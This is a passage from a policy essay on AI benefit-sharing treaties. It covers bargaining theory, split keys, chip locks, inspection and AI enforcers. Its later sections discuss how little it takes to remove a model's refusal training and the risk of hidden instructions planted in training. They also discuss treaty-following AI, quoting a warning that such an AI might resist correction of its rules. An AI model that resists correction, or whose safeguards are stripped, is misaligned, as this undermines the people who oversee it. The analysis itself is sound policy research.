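Forethought suggests that early deals might be fairer too. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who didn't know their position in society would choose the arrangement that did the most good overall. Similarly, a government that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to care how the loser is treated. But everyone knows that Kenya won't win. In the model, a country that is certain to lose would accept anything above 1 unit, so the uncertainty protects China and the United States but not Kenya. A pact that divided everything between those two countries would leave nothing for almost four-fifths of the world's people. A fairer pact would set aside a share for other countries before the two powers divided the rest.

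### The case against early commitment

The main objection to striking the bargain early is that governments would be making enormous decisions before they understood them. Forethought compares this to letting children take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts. The worry is that a government might give up resources because it can't yet imagine what it would do with them. Losing out from the deal wouldn't by itself mean a government had made a mistake, just as someone who buys fire insurance and never has a fire hasn't made one.

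In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the country's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold the vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor country's finance minister, facing a debt payment next month, might likewise sell the country's share of AI profits for too little. A treaty could prevent this by forbidding members to sell future payments or borrow against them.

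Antarctica gives some support to both sides of the argument. *U.S. Involvement in Antarctica and the Origin of the Minerals Convention*, written for the US Congress in 1989, reports that the main parties to the Antarctic Treaty decided in 1981 to negotiate rules for mining, partly because they expected to agree much more easily before anyone made a major discovery. They finished a convention in 1988. A year later, Australia decided not to ratify it and sought full environmental protection instead, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Scientists and politicians fall into step*. In 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining indefinitely.

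The lack of discoveries may well have helped them reach a deal, but within three years they no longer wanted it. They could abandon it easily because the convention hadn't taken effect and nobody was mining. An AI pact would be much harder to undo after states had spent years building on it.

One safeguard is a cap on how much anyone can promise. Forethought suggests, for example, that no individual should be able to stake more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A cap would work surprisingly well for states too. Suppose the United States and China agree that the winner will give the loser only 10% of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000 and the loser has 1,001. At even odds, this is worth about 3,000 units to each side, 30 times as much as the original gamble. A promise of 1% would raise the value from 100 to about 1,000.

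These figures follow from Forethought's model, in which avoiding near-total loss matters most, though they aren't Forethought's own. A small promise is also easier for a strong state to accept. A country with a 95% chance of winning would reject an equal split, but it would still gain from a mutual promise of 10%. However, a rival with nine times as many resources may be able to take the 10% back.

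Forethought also suggests a clause that would void a deal if either side had seriously misjudged it, given what it could have known at the time. The parties could choose a future AI model to judge this. The wording would have to distinguish such mistakes from regret, because whoever wins will wish it hadn't promised to share. If regret were enough to cancel the deal, the winner could always get out of it, leaving the loser uninsured. A pact between great powers should therefore rule out any argument for cancellation based on who won.

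### Why a time limit can start a race

States could also limit the damage from a bad deal by making it temporary. Forethought suggests that a first agreement might cover only resources that will be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. But the country that is stronger by then can demand better terms, and both sides know this in advance.

Suppose two states share $100 billion a year equally for ten years, then renegotiate according to their strength. Shortly before the deadline, either could spend $20 billion on a secret project that would raise its share to 60% for the next decade, a gain of $100 billion. If both do this, their efforts cancel out, each has wasted $20 billion and both have more dangerous AI. A state that expects its rival to start two years before the deadline has a reason to start three years before it, so the agreement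 could collapse long before it was due to expire.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and the calibre of their guns. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers it a useful comparison because it set numerical limits on technology that nobody had built yet. Any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, but not before the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937, the first year without limits, it began building the battleship Yamato, which was far heavier than the treaty had allowed. The limits held back construction for over a decade, but because the date was fixed, every navy knew when to have its new designs ready.

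AI developers could prepare for a deadline in the same way. Finke warns that companies expecting limits on training to lapse could spend the final years getting ready to expand, and that everyone with a stake would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. A company could legally buy chips and design a huge training run, then start it as soon as the treaty expired.

One remedy is to write the treaty so that it cannot simply lapse. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years, after which its members had to extend it, either for further fixed periods or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This avoided a deadline after which any member could build bombs, but countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to withhold a later extension until the nuclear powers disarmed.

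An AI treaty could make states' shares of the gains permanent, perhaps as a guaranteed minimum, and the rules for running an AGI project temporary. States have the best reason to fix their shares before they know who will win, but they will understand much better later how to run the project. With shares already settled, states would gain less from being stronger when talks reopened.

### Interim terms and reviews

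MacAskill's draft for Forethought is an interim agreement, like Intelsat's in 1964. Permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. In its note on world government, Forethought argues for an interim agreement because the project might end up governing the world, and people would design such a government much better after more thought and with AGI's help.

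If AI produced a century's worth of progress in a decade, as Forethought expects, five years would bring roughly as much change as the last fifty. The draft also sets such a high threshold for AGI that the five-year period might not start until an intelligence explosion is well under way.

The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. With 52% of the equity, the United States could block any amendment and keep the interim terms. Intelsat's interim terms lasted three years longer than planned. A treaty could discourage delay with a default that the strongest member would dislike, such as capping each country's share of the votes at 40% if there is no permanent agreement by the deadline.

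Voting shares are hard to set for a long period. Forethought points out that after AGI a country might multiply its population very quickly, through artificial wombs or digital citizens. If votes depended on current population, the country that grew fastest could take control. Fixed votes would prevent this, but they could become badly out of proportion after a few decades. One compromise would be to review the votes at set dates and ignore any population growth made possible by AGI.

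*The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) is a popular model for review clauses. It has no expiry date, but once it had been in force for 30 years, any of its main parties could call a conference to review it. Klotz stresses in *America on the Ice* that nobody is obliged to hold one. Forethought suggests that the clause may have made agreement possible when nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth.

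The clause makes the treaty slow to change. A majority at the conference can approve an amendment, but all the main parties must then ratify it. If the amendment hasn't taken effect within two years, any party can give notice to leave, which takes effect two years later. A government that disliked the treaty in 1961 would have had to wait until at least 1995 to leave by this route. Thirty years would be far too long for AI. If technology moved ten times as fast as usual, three years would bring roughly as much technological change as thirty normally do.

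The Antarctic Treaty froze claims to the continent without settling who owned it. The seven countries that had claimed parts of it kept their claims but couldn't enlarge them while the treaty was in force. A similar freeze on claims to resources in space would be easier to negotiate than a division of the resources. But it would protect the weaker side only until it ended, when the strongest state could take what it wanted. The Antarctic freeze hasn't been tested in this way, because mining there has never been profitable enough to attract anyone.

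### Leaving the treaty and lifting its limits

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. This could matter for Intelsat for AGI, because MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. The convention also lets a state leave after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

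Arms control treaties usually let a state leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the state largely judges this for itself. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members still don't accept that it did so legally, but it has built nuclear weapons anyway.

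Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, based on how quickly an outsider might catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before a rival outside the treaty could use a new one. This notice period is shorter than those in nearly three quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

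The calculation is less reassuring if the danger comes from the member that leaves. A country that already had 100,000 H100 chips in its monitored data centres could pass the training limit in MIRI's draft about three hours after its notice expired. Other members would need to use the four months to prepare their response rather than wait to see what the country did.

Finke also compares ways to relax limits on training once AI becomes safer. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed has a goal that would end the treaty once members reached it. Finke rates seven options on how well each would track the real danger, how easily members could tell whether its condition applied, how much freedom it would leave them and how well it has worked before.

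| Way to relax or end the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
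| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members agree on later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show why the choice is difficult. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety is the best guide to the danger, but members might disagree about how to measure it. In a test Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours trying to break an AI system's safeguards, and nobody got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. Treaty limits tied to the earlier result would have ended too soon.

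If the end of the limits depended on a count of AI incidents, a government that wanted them to continue could cause a few more incidents. One database recorded 370 in 2025. A year with few incidents would also be weak evidence about the much stronger systems that would follow. If the limits instead lasted until countries formed a global AI project, any country whose participation the treaty required could keep them in force by refusing to join, which would give it a great deal of power.

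Finke recommends a compromise in which limits would apply for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes human control. If the members couldn't agree on conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This gives researchers time to work out what safety would require, but because the limits expire by default, a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait. Keeping the limits until members agreed to change them would be safer, but governments would be less willing to sign. Finke suggests a possible middle course, in which a chosen group of members could approve the next phase without everyone's consent.

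### A convention triggered by AI progress

Governments could begin negotiations when AI crosses an agreed threshold of capability, rather than on a set date. Forethought has sketched an international convention that would work this way. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for one month at that point, and would invite other countries to help draft treaties on the problems ahead.

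A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, using technical tests and data on investment and the economy. Countries could send delegates only if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights. The delegates would discuss limits on further development, control of new weapons, ownership of resources in space and ways to protect democracy if machines replaced soldiers and police. The United States would probably still have the final say.

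The threshold for pausing to negotiate has to be late enough that politicians take the danger seriously and AI can help with the drafting, but early enough that no country is already far more powerful than the rest. There may be no such moment. If progress took only weeks, the leading country might be too far ahead to catch before the delegates arrived. If it took decades, ordinary diplomacy would probably be enough. An expert panel might also mistake a good test score for the start of an intelligence explosion, and governments might then be reluctant to pause a second time.

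A month's pause is a fairly small sacrifice for a country with a comfortable lead, but estimates in June 2026 put the United States' lead at three to eight months. If Chinese developers kept working, the United States would give up between an eighth and a third of that lead. Those developers would have a reason to pause too, since their government would otherwise have no delegates at the convention. A pause would also give rivals another month to steal model weights.

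One month is very little time to write several treaties. Klotz describes how the twelve countries that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty held about 60 preparatory meetings, starting in June 1958, before their formal conference opened in October 1959. The conference took less than two months because they had already settled many of the issues. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Robert Kennedy, who helped negotiate during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision. A convention on AI would need nearly complete drafts before it began, and perhaps the right to extend the pause.

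Forethought doubts that the technical details and enforcement would work, and it published the idea as unfinished research it doesn't plan to pursue. Waiting is also risky under the bargaining model. By the time AI crossed the threshold, the United States might have a 95% chance of winning, and it would then reject the equal split it might have accepted at even odds. Governments could reduce this risk by signing a small mutual promise now, such as the 10% share, and letting the convention decide whether to increase it.

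## What would keep the strongest member to the bargain?

If the United States and China each promised the other 10% of whatever they won, the promises would be valuable only if the winner paid. By the time payment was due, the winner might be too strong for anyone to make it pay. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state can't easily bind itself today to do something it will have good reason not to do tomorrow, and the states that depend on its promise know this.

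### Why the weaker side might act first

A commitment problem can start a war that neither side wants. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) showed that this can happen even if both states agree on who is stronger and neither is especially greedy. A state that is losing ground compares fighting now with the terms it will have to accept later. It may attack because it fears those terms, even if it doesn't expect anyone to invade.

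Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't push too hard against Austria-Hungary in the Balkans. But once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way, so Russia would have pushed anyway. Fearon thinks the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, although he doubts this problem alone caused the war.

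Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus the total the sides could secure by fighting.

Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of it. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 a year to each. Both would prefer a permanent equal split, which gives each of them 50. But suppose one state's chance of winning is about to rise to 80%. It will soon be able to get 0.8 × 80 = 64 by fighting and won't settle for less, so the other state will be left with at most 36. That is worse than 40, so the other state would do better to attack now. The rising state could offer the other all 100 in the first year, but a patient government wouldn't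 accept one good year in exchange for a permanent loss.

A more destructive war makes waiting more attractive. If war would destroy half of what the states share, fighting now is worth only 25 to the weaker state, which would keep 60 by waiting. This is a reason to expect nuclear powers to be cautious. But the calculation assumes that a later war would be just as destructive. If AI let the leader disarm its rival without bloodshed, as MacAskill and Hadshar think it might, the leader would have no reason to leave its rival anything, and the rival would do better to fight now for 25 than to wait.

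Researchers disagree about how likely such a war is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call economic shifts large and fast enough to cause preventive wars "exceedingly rare". An intelligence explosion would be one of these rare shifts, but the danger is much smaller if AI spreads through the economy over several decades, as electricity did.

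Fearon's theory also suggests that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because its rivals then have less reason to attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, for this reason. The leader in AI would therefore have a selfish motive to share power, provided that it couldn't take it back.

### Why reputation, sanctions and courts would fail

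States usually keep promises to powerful partners because they will need those partners again. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) conclude that reputation alone probably couldn't reassure countries that fear an American decisive strategic advantage. Other countries can punish a broken promise only if they get another chance, and a state with such an advantage may no longer care whether they trade with it. American voters might not punish their president either, if breaking the promise seemed to make them richer or safer.

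Sanctions would also deter the strongest member less as its economy grew. A trade embargo that cost the United States $500 billion a year would take about 1.6% of its output today. If AI made its economy ten times larger, the same loss would be 0.16%.

International courts have no means of forcing a powerful state to obey their rulings. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A state's own laws may not restrain its use of AI weapons either. Patell and Guest discuss a 2014 bill that would have required the US president to consult Congress about combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. That requirement might not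 apply to an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

Expensive gestures wouldn't help much, because other countries would learn very little from them. Suppose the United States spent $100 billion only to show its good intentions. A government that sincerely planned to keep the treaty might pay this to avoid a war. But a government that planned to dominate everyone would pay it too, and would have more to gain, since avoiding a war now would let it win everything later. Even if other countries correctly judged the president to be sincere, the next president might not be, or the same one might change after acquiring so much power.

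*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends building trust in small, reversible steps while ordinary diplomacy still works. For example, China could stop its most advanced AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke the deal. This is a sensible start, but it protects China only as long as restarting would let it catch up.

But other governments may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that these governments don't know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, or whether it would use one against them. If China gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, it sees a 12.5% risk of domination. A safeguard that halved the chance of the United States using its advantage against China would cut that risk to about 6%, which might be low enough that China wouldn't risk a nuclear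 war to prevent it. An imperfect safeguard can therefore be useful, especially if it works before anyone has pulled far ahead.

### Dividing the data centres, switches and keys

The most direct safeguard is to avoid putting the whole AI project on the strongest member's territory. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI plan would put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could use them without six founders' consent.

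Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, in effect a very long number, can read it. With threshold encryption, several parties hold shares of the key, and at least a set number of them must act together to use it.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to split a key. Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The designer picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 3x + 5, and gives each country one point on it. The United States gets (1, 8), Japan gets (2, 11) and the Netherlands gets (3, 14). Any two countries can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One country alone can't find the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries out of nine, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to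 determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which too few points give no clues about the key.

Under the rule in Forethought's plan, six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States, and they would have half of the computing power to run them on. Washington would be unlikely to agree to that. The designers could instead lock the weights twice, with one key for the United States and another that required five of the other eight founders to use. But if the United States then left and took its key, neither side could unlock the model.

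Split keys protect a stored model better than one in daily use, because a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Once six founders have approved a model for use in Texas, machines in Texas hold a readable copy. Some chips decrypt data only inside the processor, but researchers have broken similar protections when they could tamper with the hardware, and a host government would have plenty of time and engineers. Computing on data that stays encrypted is possible but much slower.

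If the United States secretly copied the weights, the shut-off switches wouldn't stop it from using them, because they would control only the project's own data centres and American companies own many others. Forethought's draft limits who may train the largest models, but it lets members keep buying advanced chips. To make copying less useful, the treaty would also have to require monitoring of large private data centres, as MIRI's does.

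If the United States openly seized the data centres on its territory, its soldiers could soon reverse a switch that only cut the power. Chips that stopped working unless they received a new code every day from enough of the founders would be safer. Seizing the buildings would then give the United States only a day's use, unless its engineers could remove the locks. Patell and Guest note that countries already put code locks on nuclear weapons. These locks stop an officer from firing a weapon without permission, but they don't constrain the military as a whole. It is much harder to make a lock that can withstand the government that owns the building.

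The plan also doesn't specify how many founders would have to agree to shut down a data centre. If one were enough, New Zealand could switch off an AI that hospitals in all nine countries relied on. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown. Requiring agreement from any four of the other eight would avoid both problems, though the United States would still have a strong reason to build a backup that nobody else could switch off.

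Patell and Guest describe a related idea, in which the United States would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might find the loss of a cash deposit trivial after an intelligence explosion, but a country that runs half of its AI on chips abroad stands to lose half of its AI however rich it has become. However, the United States could build replacements at home before breaking the promise, or capture the chips by force. The host would have to notice the violation and act before American forces arrived.

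These arrangements would work best early on. An American seizure would be public, and the other founders would still have their half of the computing power, so they might have time to respond. The arrangements would be much less effective against a state that already had a superintelligence working for it, because that system could look for flaws in every safeguard.

### What inspectors could check

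All these safeguards depend on knowing what the other members are doing. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could verify limits on training because advanced AI takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips. No AI treaty has tested this yet, but arms control and police work already use some of the methods.

| What members want to know | Methods that exist | What still needs research or development |
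|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, power use, intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections | A complete count of chips already sold |
| What a known data centre is doing | Inspectors with constant physical access | Tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews and whistleblowers | A reliable way to find small, secret groups |
| Whether a model would refuse a forbidden order | Tests of the model | Proof that it would always refuse, and that nobody has altered it since |

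Large projects are the easiest to find. The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could pass the limit in Forethought's draft within months, use about 70 megawatts at full power, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full speed would pass MIRI's much lower limit in about 12 days, but it uses less than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs much better inspections than one with a high limit.

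Monitoring built into the chips could reduce the need for visits. Scher and colleagues want governments to develop it but would start with inspectors on site. Some researchers have proposed chips that would enforce agreed rules themselves, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size. Patell and Guest cite an estimate from these researchers that the technology might take "several years" to develop, so a treaty signed soon would have to work without it.

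Inspectors who confirm that an American company is following the rules may also see how it trains its models, and that knowledge could help China build better ones. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak secrets. This is a smaller problem for a joint project, whose members already share some of their technology, than for a treaty between rivals.

The hardest thing to prove would be that the United States had no hidden models, because inspectors might examine every model it showed them and still miss one in a secret data centre. Patell and Guest think ruling this out might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Members could start now by recording each new chip as it leaves the factory, but that would miss the millions of chips companies have already bought.

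### Growing in step

Another approach is to keep any member from becoming strong enough to ignore the others. Forethought suggests that the United States and China could agree to grow in proportion to each other, with each watching the other and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if each side could observe the other's resources and abilities, both cared enough about the future, and no single violation could give either side a decisive advantage.

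In the theory of repeated games, a state keeps to a bargain if cheating would lose it more in future cooperation than it would gain now. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year to each side. A state that cheats gets 16 in the first year, but only 4 in every later year because the other side retaliates. It gains 6 now and loses 6 every year after. Let δ be the value that a state places on next year compared with this year, so that δ = 0.9 means next year counts 90% as much. The future losses are then worth 6 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating leaves the state no better off if this is at least 6, which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Most governments are probably patient enough for that.

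The result changes if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. Suppose a secret project might give the cheater an advantage worth 100 a year for good. If success were certain, the cheater would be better off every year, and greater patience would only make cheating more attractive. With δ at 0.9, a state that doesn't mind risk should cheat whenever its chance of success is above about 5.6%. A cautious state would want better odds, but it would also have to worry that its rival was less cautious.

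Fearon compares this situation to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet every day for years doesn't deter them, because whoever is shot first can't retaliate.

Arms control treaties have dealt with this by making a decisive move harder. Forethought points to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could attack and expect to escape retaliation. Similarly, each side in an AI treaty could leave the other some means of disabling its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea in 2025, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction".

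This would make peace more stable only if a country could still strike back after losing its own data centres. Otherwise each side would have a reason to attack first. Suppose that whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and that a war would cost each side 15% of what is at stake. Each side could then expect 55%, after costs, from attacking first. By Fearon's reasoning, no division could keep the peace, because the two sides together would need 110%.

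Speed is another difficulty. Inspections every three months are adequate if a violation takes years to matter, but not during an intelligence explosion. Balanced growth would therefore have to come with continuous monitoring or a limit on how fast members could go. The limit would reduce the gains they were trying to share, but it would give the other safeguards time to work.

### AI systems that follow the treaty

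Most treaty violations need the help of many people, such as soldiers, engineers and clerks. If AI did their jobs, the treaty's members could design it to refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. One reason it gives is that countries behind in AI may expect that, as the gap grows, the leader will break its promises to share the benefits.

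An American official might tell the AI that manages a joint project's computers to give Kenya's share of computing time to the US Air Force. The AI would check the order against the text of the treaty. If it found a violation, it would refuse and perhaps report the order to the other members. The idea builds on law-following AI, which applies the same principle to ordinary laws. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out that field's main concepts and open questions.

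Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that AI without such limits would make treaties weaker than they are today. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to a newspaper, and they may fear prison or sanctions. An AI that obeys only its government does none of this. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite experiments in which machines obeyed requests to cheat much more often than people did. This is a strong reason to care what governments' AI systems will refuse to do, even if treaty-following AI never becomes reliable enough to make a superpower keep its word.

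The proposal needs AI that can interpret a treaty and act on its interpretation. *Mind The Gap* (2026) calls this assumption a technical gap. Interpretation would be difficult even for a good lawyer. Forethought's draft promises countries in good standing a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, and an AI trained by an American company might have an American idea of fairness. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the AI apply the usual international rules for interpreting treaties, or creating a special body to settle disputes. A precise clause, such as one that gives Kenya 76,000 AI workers, would leave less to argue about.

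Making an AI reliably refuse orders that would break the treaty is a separate problem. Users already find ways around safeguards, and Patell and Guest point out that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse. The leading state could show inspectors a treaty-following model and alter it afterward. Treaty-following AI therefore can't replace measures like split keys or locked chips, because it would need something like them to protect it.

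Even an unaltered model might not be enough. It might refuse to plan an attack but help design a better engine, which the army could put in a missile. It might also help build its own successor, so it would have to insist that the successor follow the treaty too. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous, because an AI that resists changes to its rules would also resist people trying to correct a mistake in them.

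A government could also stop using the AI. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes this point about a commitment that depends on altering an agent's weights, since its user could shut the agent down. The US Air Force could replace a system that refused its orders with an older one that obeyed them. It would lose little by switching if the older system were nearly as good, but a great deal if the whole government ran on treaty-following AI.

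Forethought considers a stronger version, in which each side gives AI systems the power to retaliate automatically. Leaders may not want to retaliate after a violation, because it would only add to the damage. The threat would be more believable if an AI were certain to retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was similarly designed to launch nuclear missiles after an attack that had killed the country's leaders. Forethought thinks AI could do this much less crudely, with a small response to a small violation. A country could also install a system that would damage its own assets if it broke the treaty.

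One danger of automatic retaliation is a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report to be false. A machine that had to retaliate would have left him no such choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also warns that AI commitments could make extortion easier. A state could program its AI to attack unless others paid, then claim it could no longer call off the attack. Automatic responses seem acceptable only for measures that members can quickly reverse, such as a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

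### A jointly built enforcer

Members could also create an independent force to protect the treaty. Forethought imagines the United States and China building an impartial military, run by AI systems that are bound to enforce the terms and strong enough to deter either country from breaking them.

The UN Charter of 1945 contains a similar plan, under which members would put armed forces at the Security Council's disposal, but the great powers never agreed on how large these forces should be or where to base them. The UN still depends on countries to volunteer troops for each peacekeeping mission.

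A stronger enforcer could do more, but it would also be more tempting to capture. Suppose the United States has a military strength of 100 and China has 80, and that strengths add up. An enforcer with a strength of 30 could protect China, because together they would have 110. But if the United States captured it, the American lead would grow from 20 to 50. An enforcer would need more than 100 to defeat the United States without help, and whoever captured an enforcer that strong would control the world. It would need more than 180 to protect Kenya from both powers acting together.

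Forethought says a world police force would be so valuable that capturing it would become "the highest-stakes game in town". It thinks putting an AI in control of the force could reduce this danger, since both countries would design the AI together and could in principle make its motives easy to check and hard to tamper with. That would solve the problem if it were possible, but inspectors can't yet do the verification it requires. An American engineer might hide an instruction in the AI's training that no Chinese inspector could find. The AI would also need chips, electricity and repairs, and its suppliers might gain some control over it.

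A smaller enforcer is the safer choice for a first treaty. It could guard the data centres and the machines that hold the keys, with enough strength to delay a seizure for a few days but not to conquer anyone. Its main job would be to give the other members time to respond. It couldn't compel a state that already had a decisive advantage, but neither could any force the members were likely to approve.

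### Joint development and mutual dependence

The last approach is to make the strongest member need the others. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib proposed in 2025 that major powers that might otherwise race should develop frontier AI together. If the United States and China shared a single leading project, neither would have a separate programme with which to overtake the other. Forethought compares this with a broader merger, in which countries gradually combine functions they used to carry out separately.

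The European Union is the best-known example. In 1951 France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put coal and steel, industries they would have needed for another war, under a common authority. Later they and new members combined their trade policies, and many adopted a single currency. War between France and Germany now seems almost unthinkable. But these countries also had democratic governments, American protection and a common fear of the Soviet Union, so it is hard to tell how much of the peace came from the merger.

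Dependence hasn't always prevented conflict. In 2021 Russia supplied around 40% of the European Union's imported gas, and the EU was by far its largest gas customer. Russia still invaded Ukraine the following year. Members can also leave a union, as Britain left the EU in 2020. Leaving was expensive and took years, but Britain could afford it.

Joint development would hold the United States to a treaty only if the project needed something the United States couldn't replace. Dutch chipmaking machines meet that test today. But a very capable AI might help American engineers design their own, and the Netherlands would then lose its leverage when the stakes were highest.

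Joint work also teaches each partner to do the work alone. British scientists helped build the first atomic bomb, and after the United States ended the cooperation in 1946, Britain used what they had learned to build its own by 1952. Chinese and American engineers in a joint AI project would learn each other's methods. That could leave both sides better prepared for a race if the project broke up, but it would also keep their abilities closer, making it harder for either to gain a decisive lead.

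Forethought suggests combining several of these methods, and is more hopeful than not that a great-power deal could hold. The combination would be much stronger if its parts failed for different reasons. If three independent safeguards each had a 30% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be only about 3%. But shut-off switches, split keys and treaty-following AI might all rely on the same locked chips, and a single flaw in those chips could defeat all three. Data centres on foreign soil would still be a safeguard in that case, because the United States would have to send soldiers to take them.

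## Would the United States, China and other states sign?

A sharing treaty would be worth little without the United States, and the Trump administration's stated aim is to win the AI race. Its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In July 2026 President Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period", which GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) quotes as a cause for alarm. In September he rejected "globalist" control of AI (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*).

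Trump's remark describes a winner-takes-all future, which gives cautious states the best reason to bargain early. But a state that is nearly sure of winning, or doesn't mind risk, may refuse an equal split. Either reason could explain why Trump draws the opposite conclusion.

Trump's administration may be less united than his speeches suggest. In October he announced a Superintelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to keep America dominant, according to International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026). But Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the group would first have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

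The name of the force is misleading. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (The White House's *Fact Sheet*, 2026), which means the new term covers even simple software such as spam filters. American officials now call their joint talks with China the "SI Dialogue", while Chinese officials call them the "AI Dialogue", so a treaty between the two countries would need its own definitions.

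Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump's position didn't change. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). The new Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but it can't make a president negotiate. Even a willing president would need two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, a requirement that has kept the United States out of the Law of the Sea Convention. A president could instead sign an executive agreement, as the United States did for Intelsat in 1964, but Congress would still have to pay for a joint project.

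### What the United States would gain and lose

Saving money is a weaker reason for the United States to share than it looks, though it is the first of several that Forethought lists. Suppose a joint project has to raise $1 trillion. Countries in good standing get their 10% of the equity free, so investors pay for the other 90%. If everyone pays the same price per share, the United States pays 52/90 of the total, or about $578 billion, and receives 52% of the earnings. Compared with funding the project alone, it saves $422 billion and gives up 48% of the earnings. That is a good trade only if the project earns less than about $880 billion over its lifetime, which would mean the project lost money.

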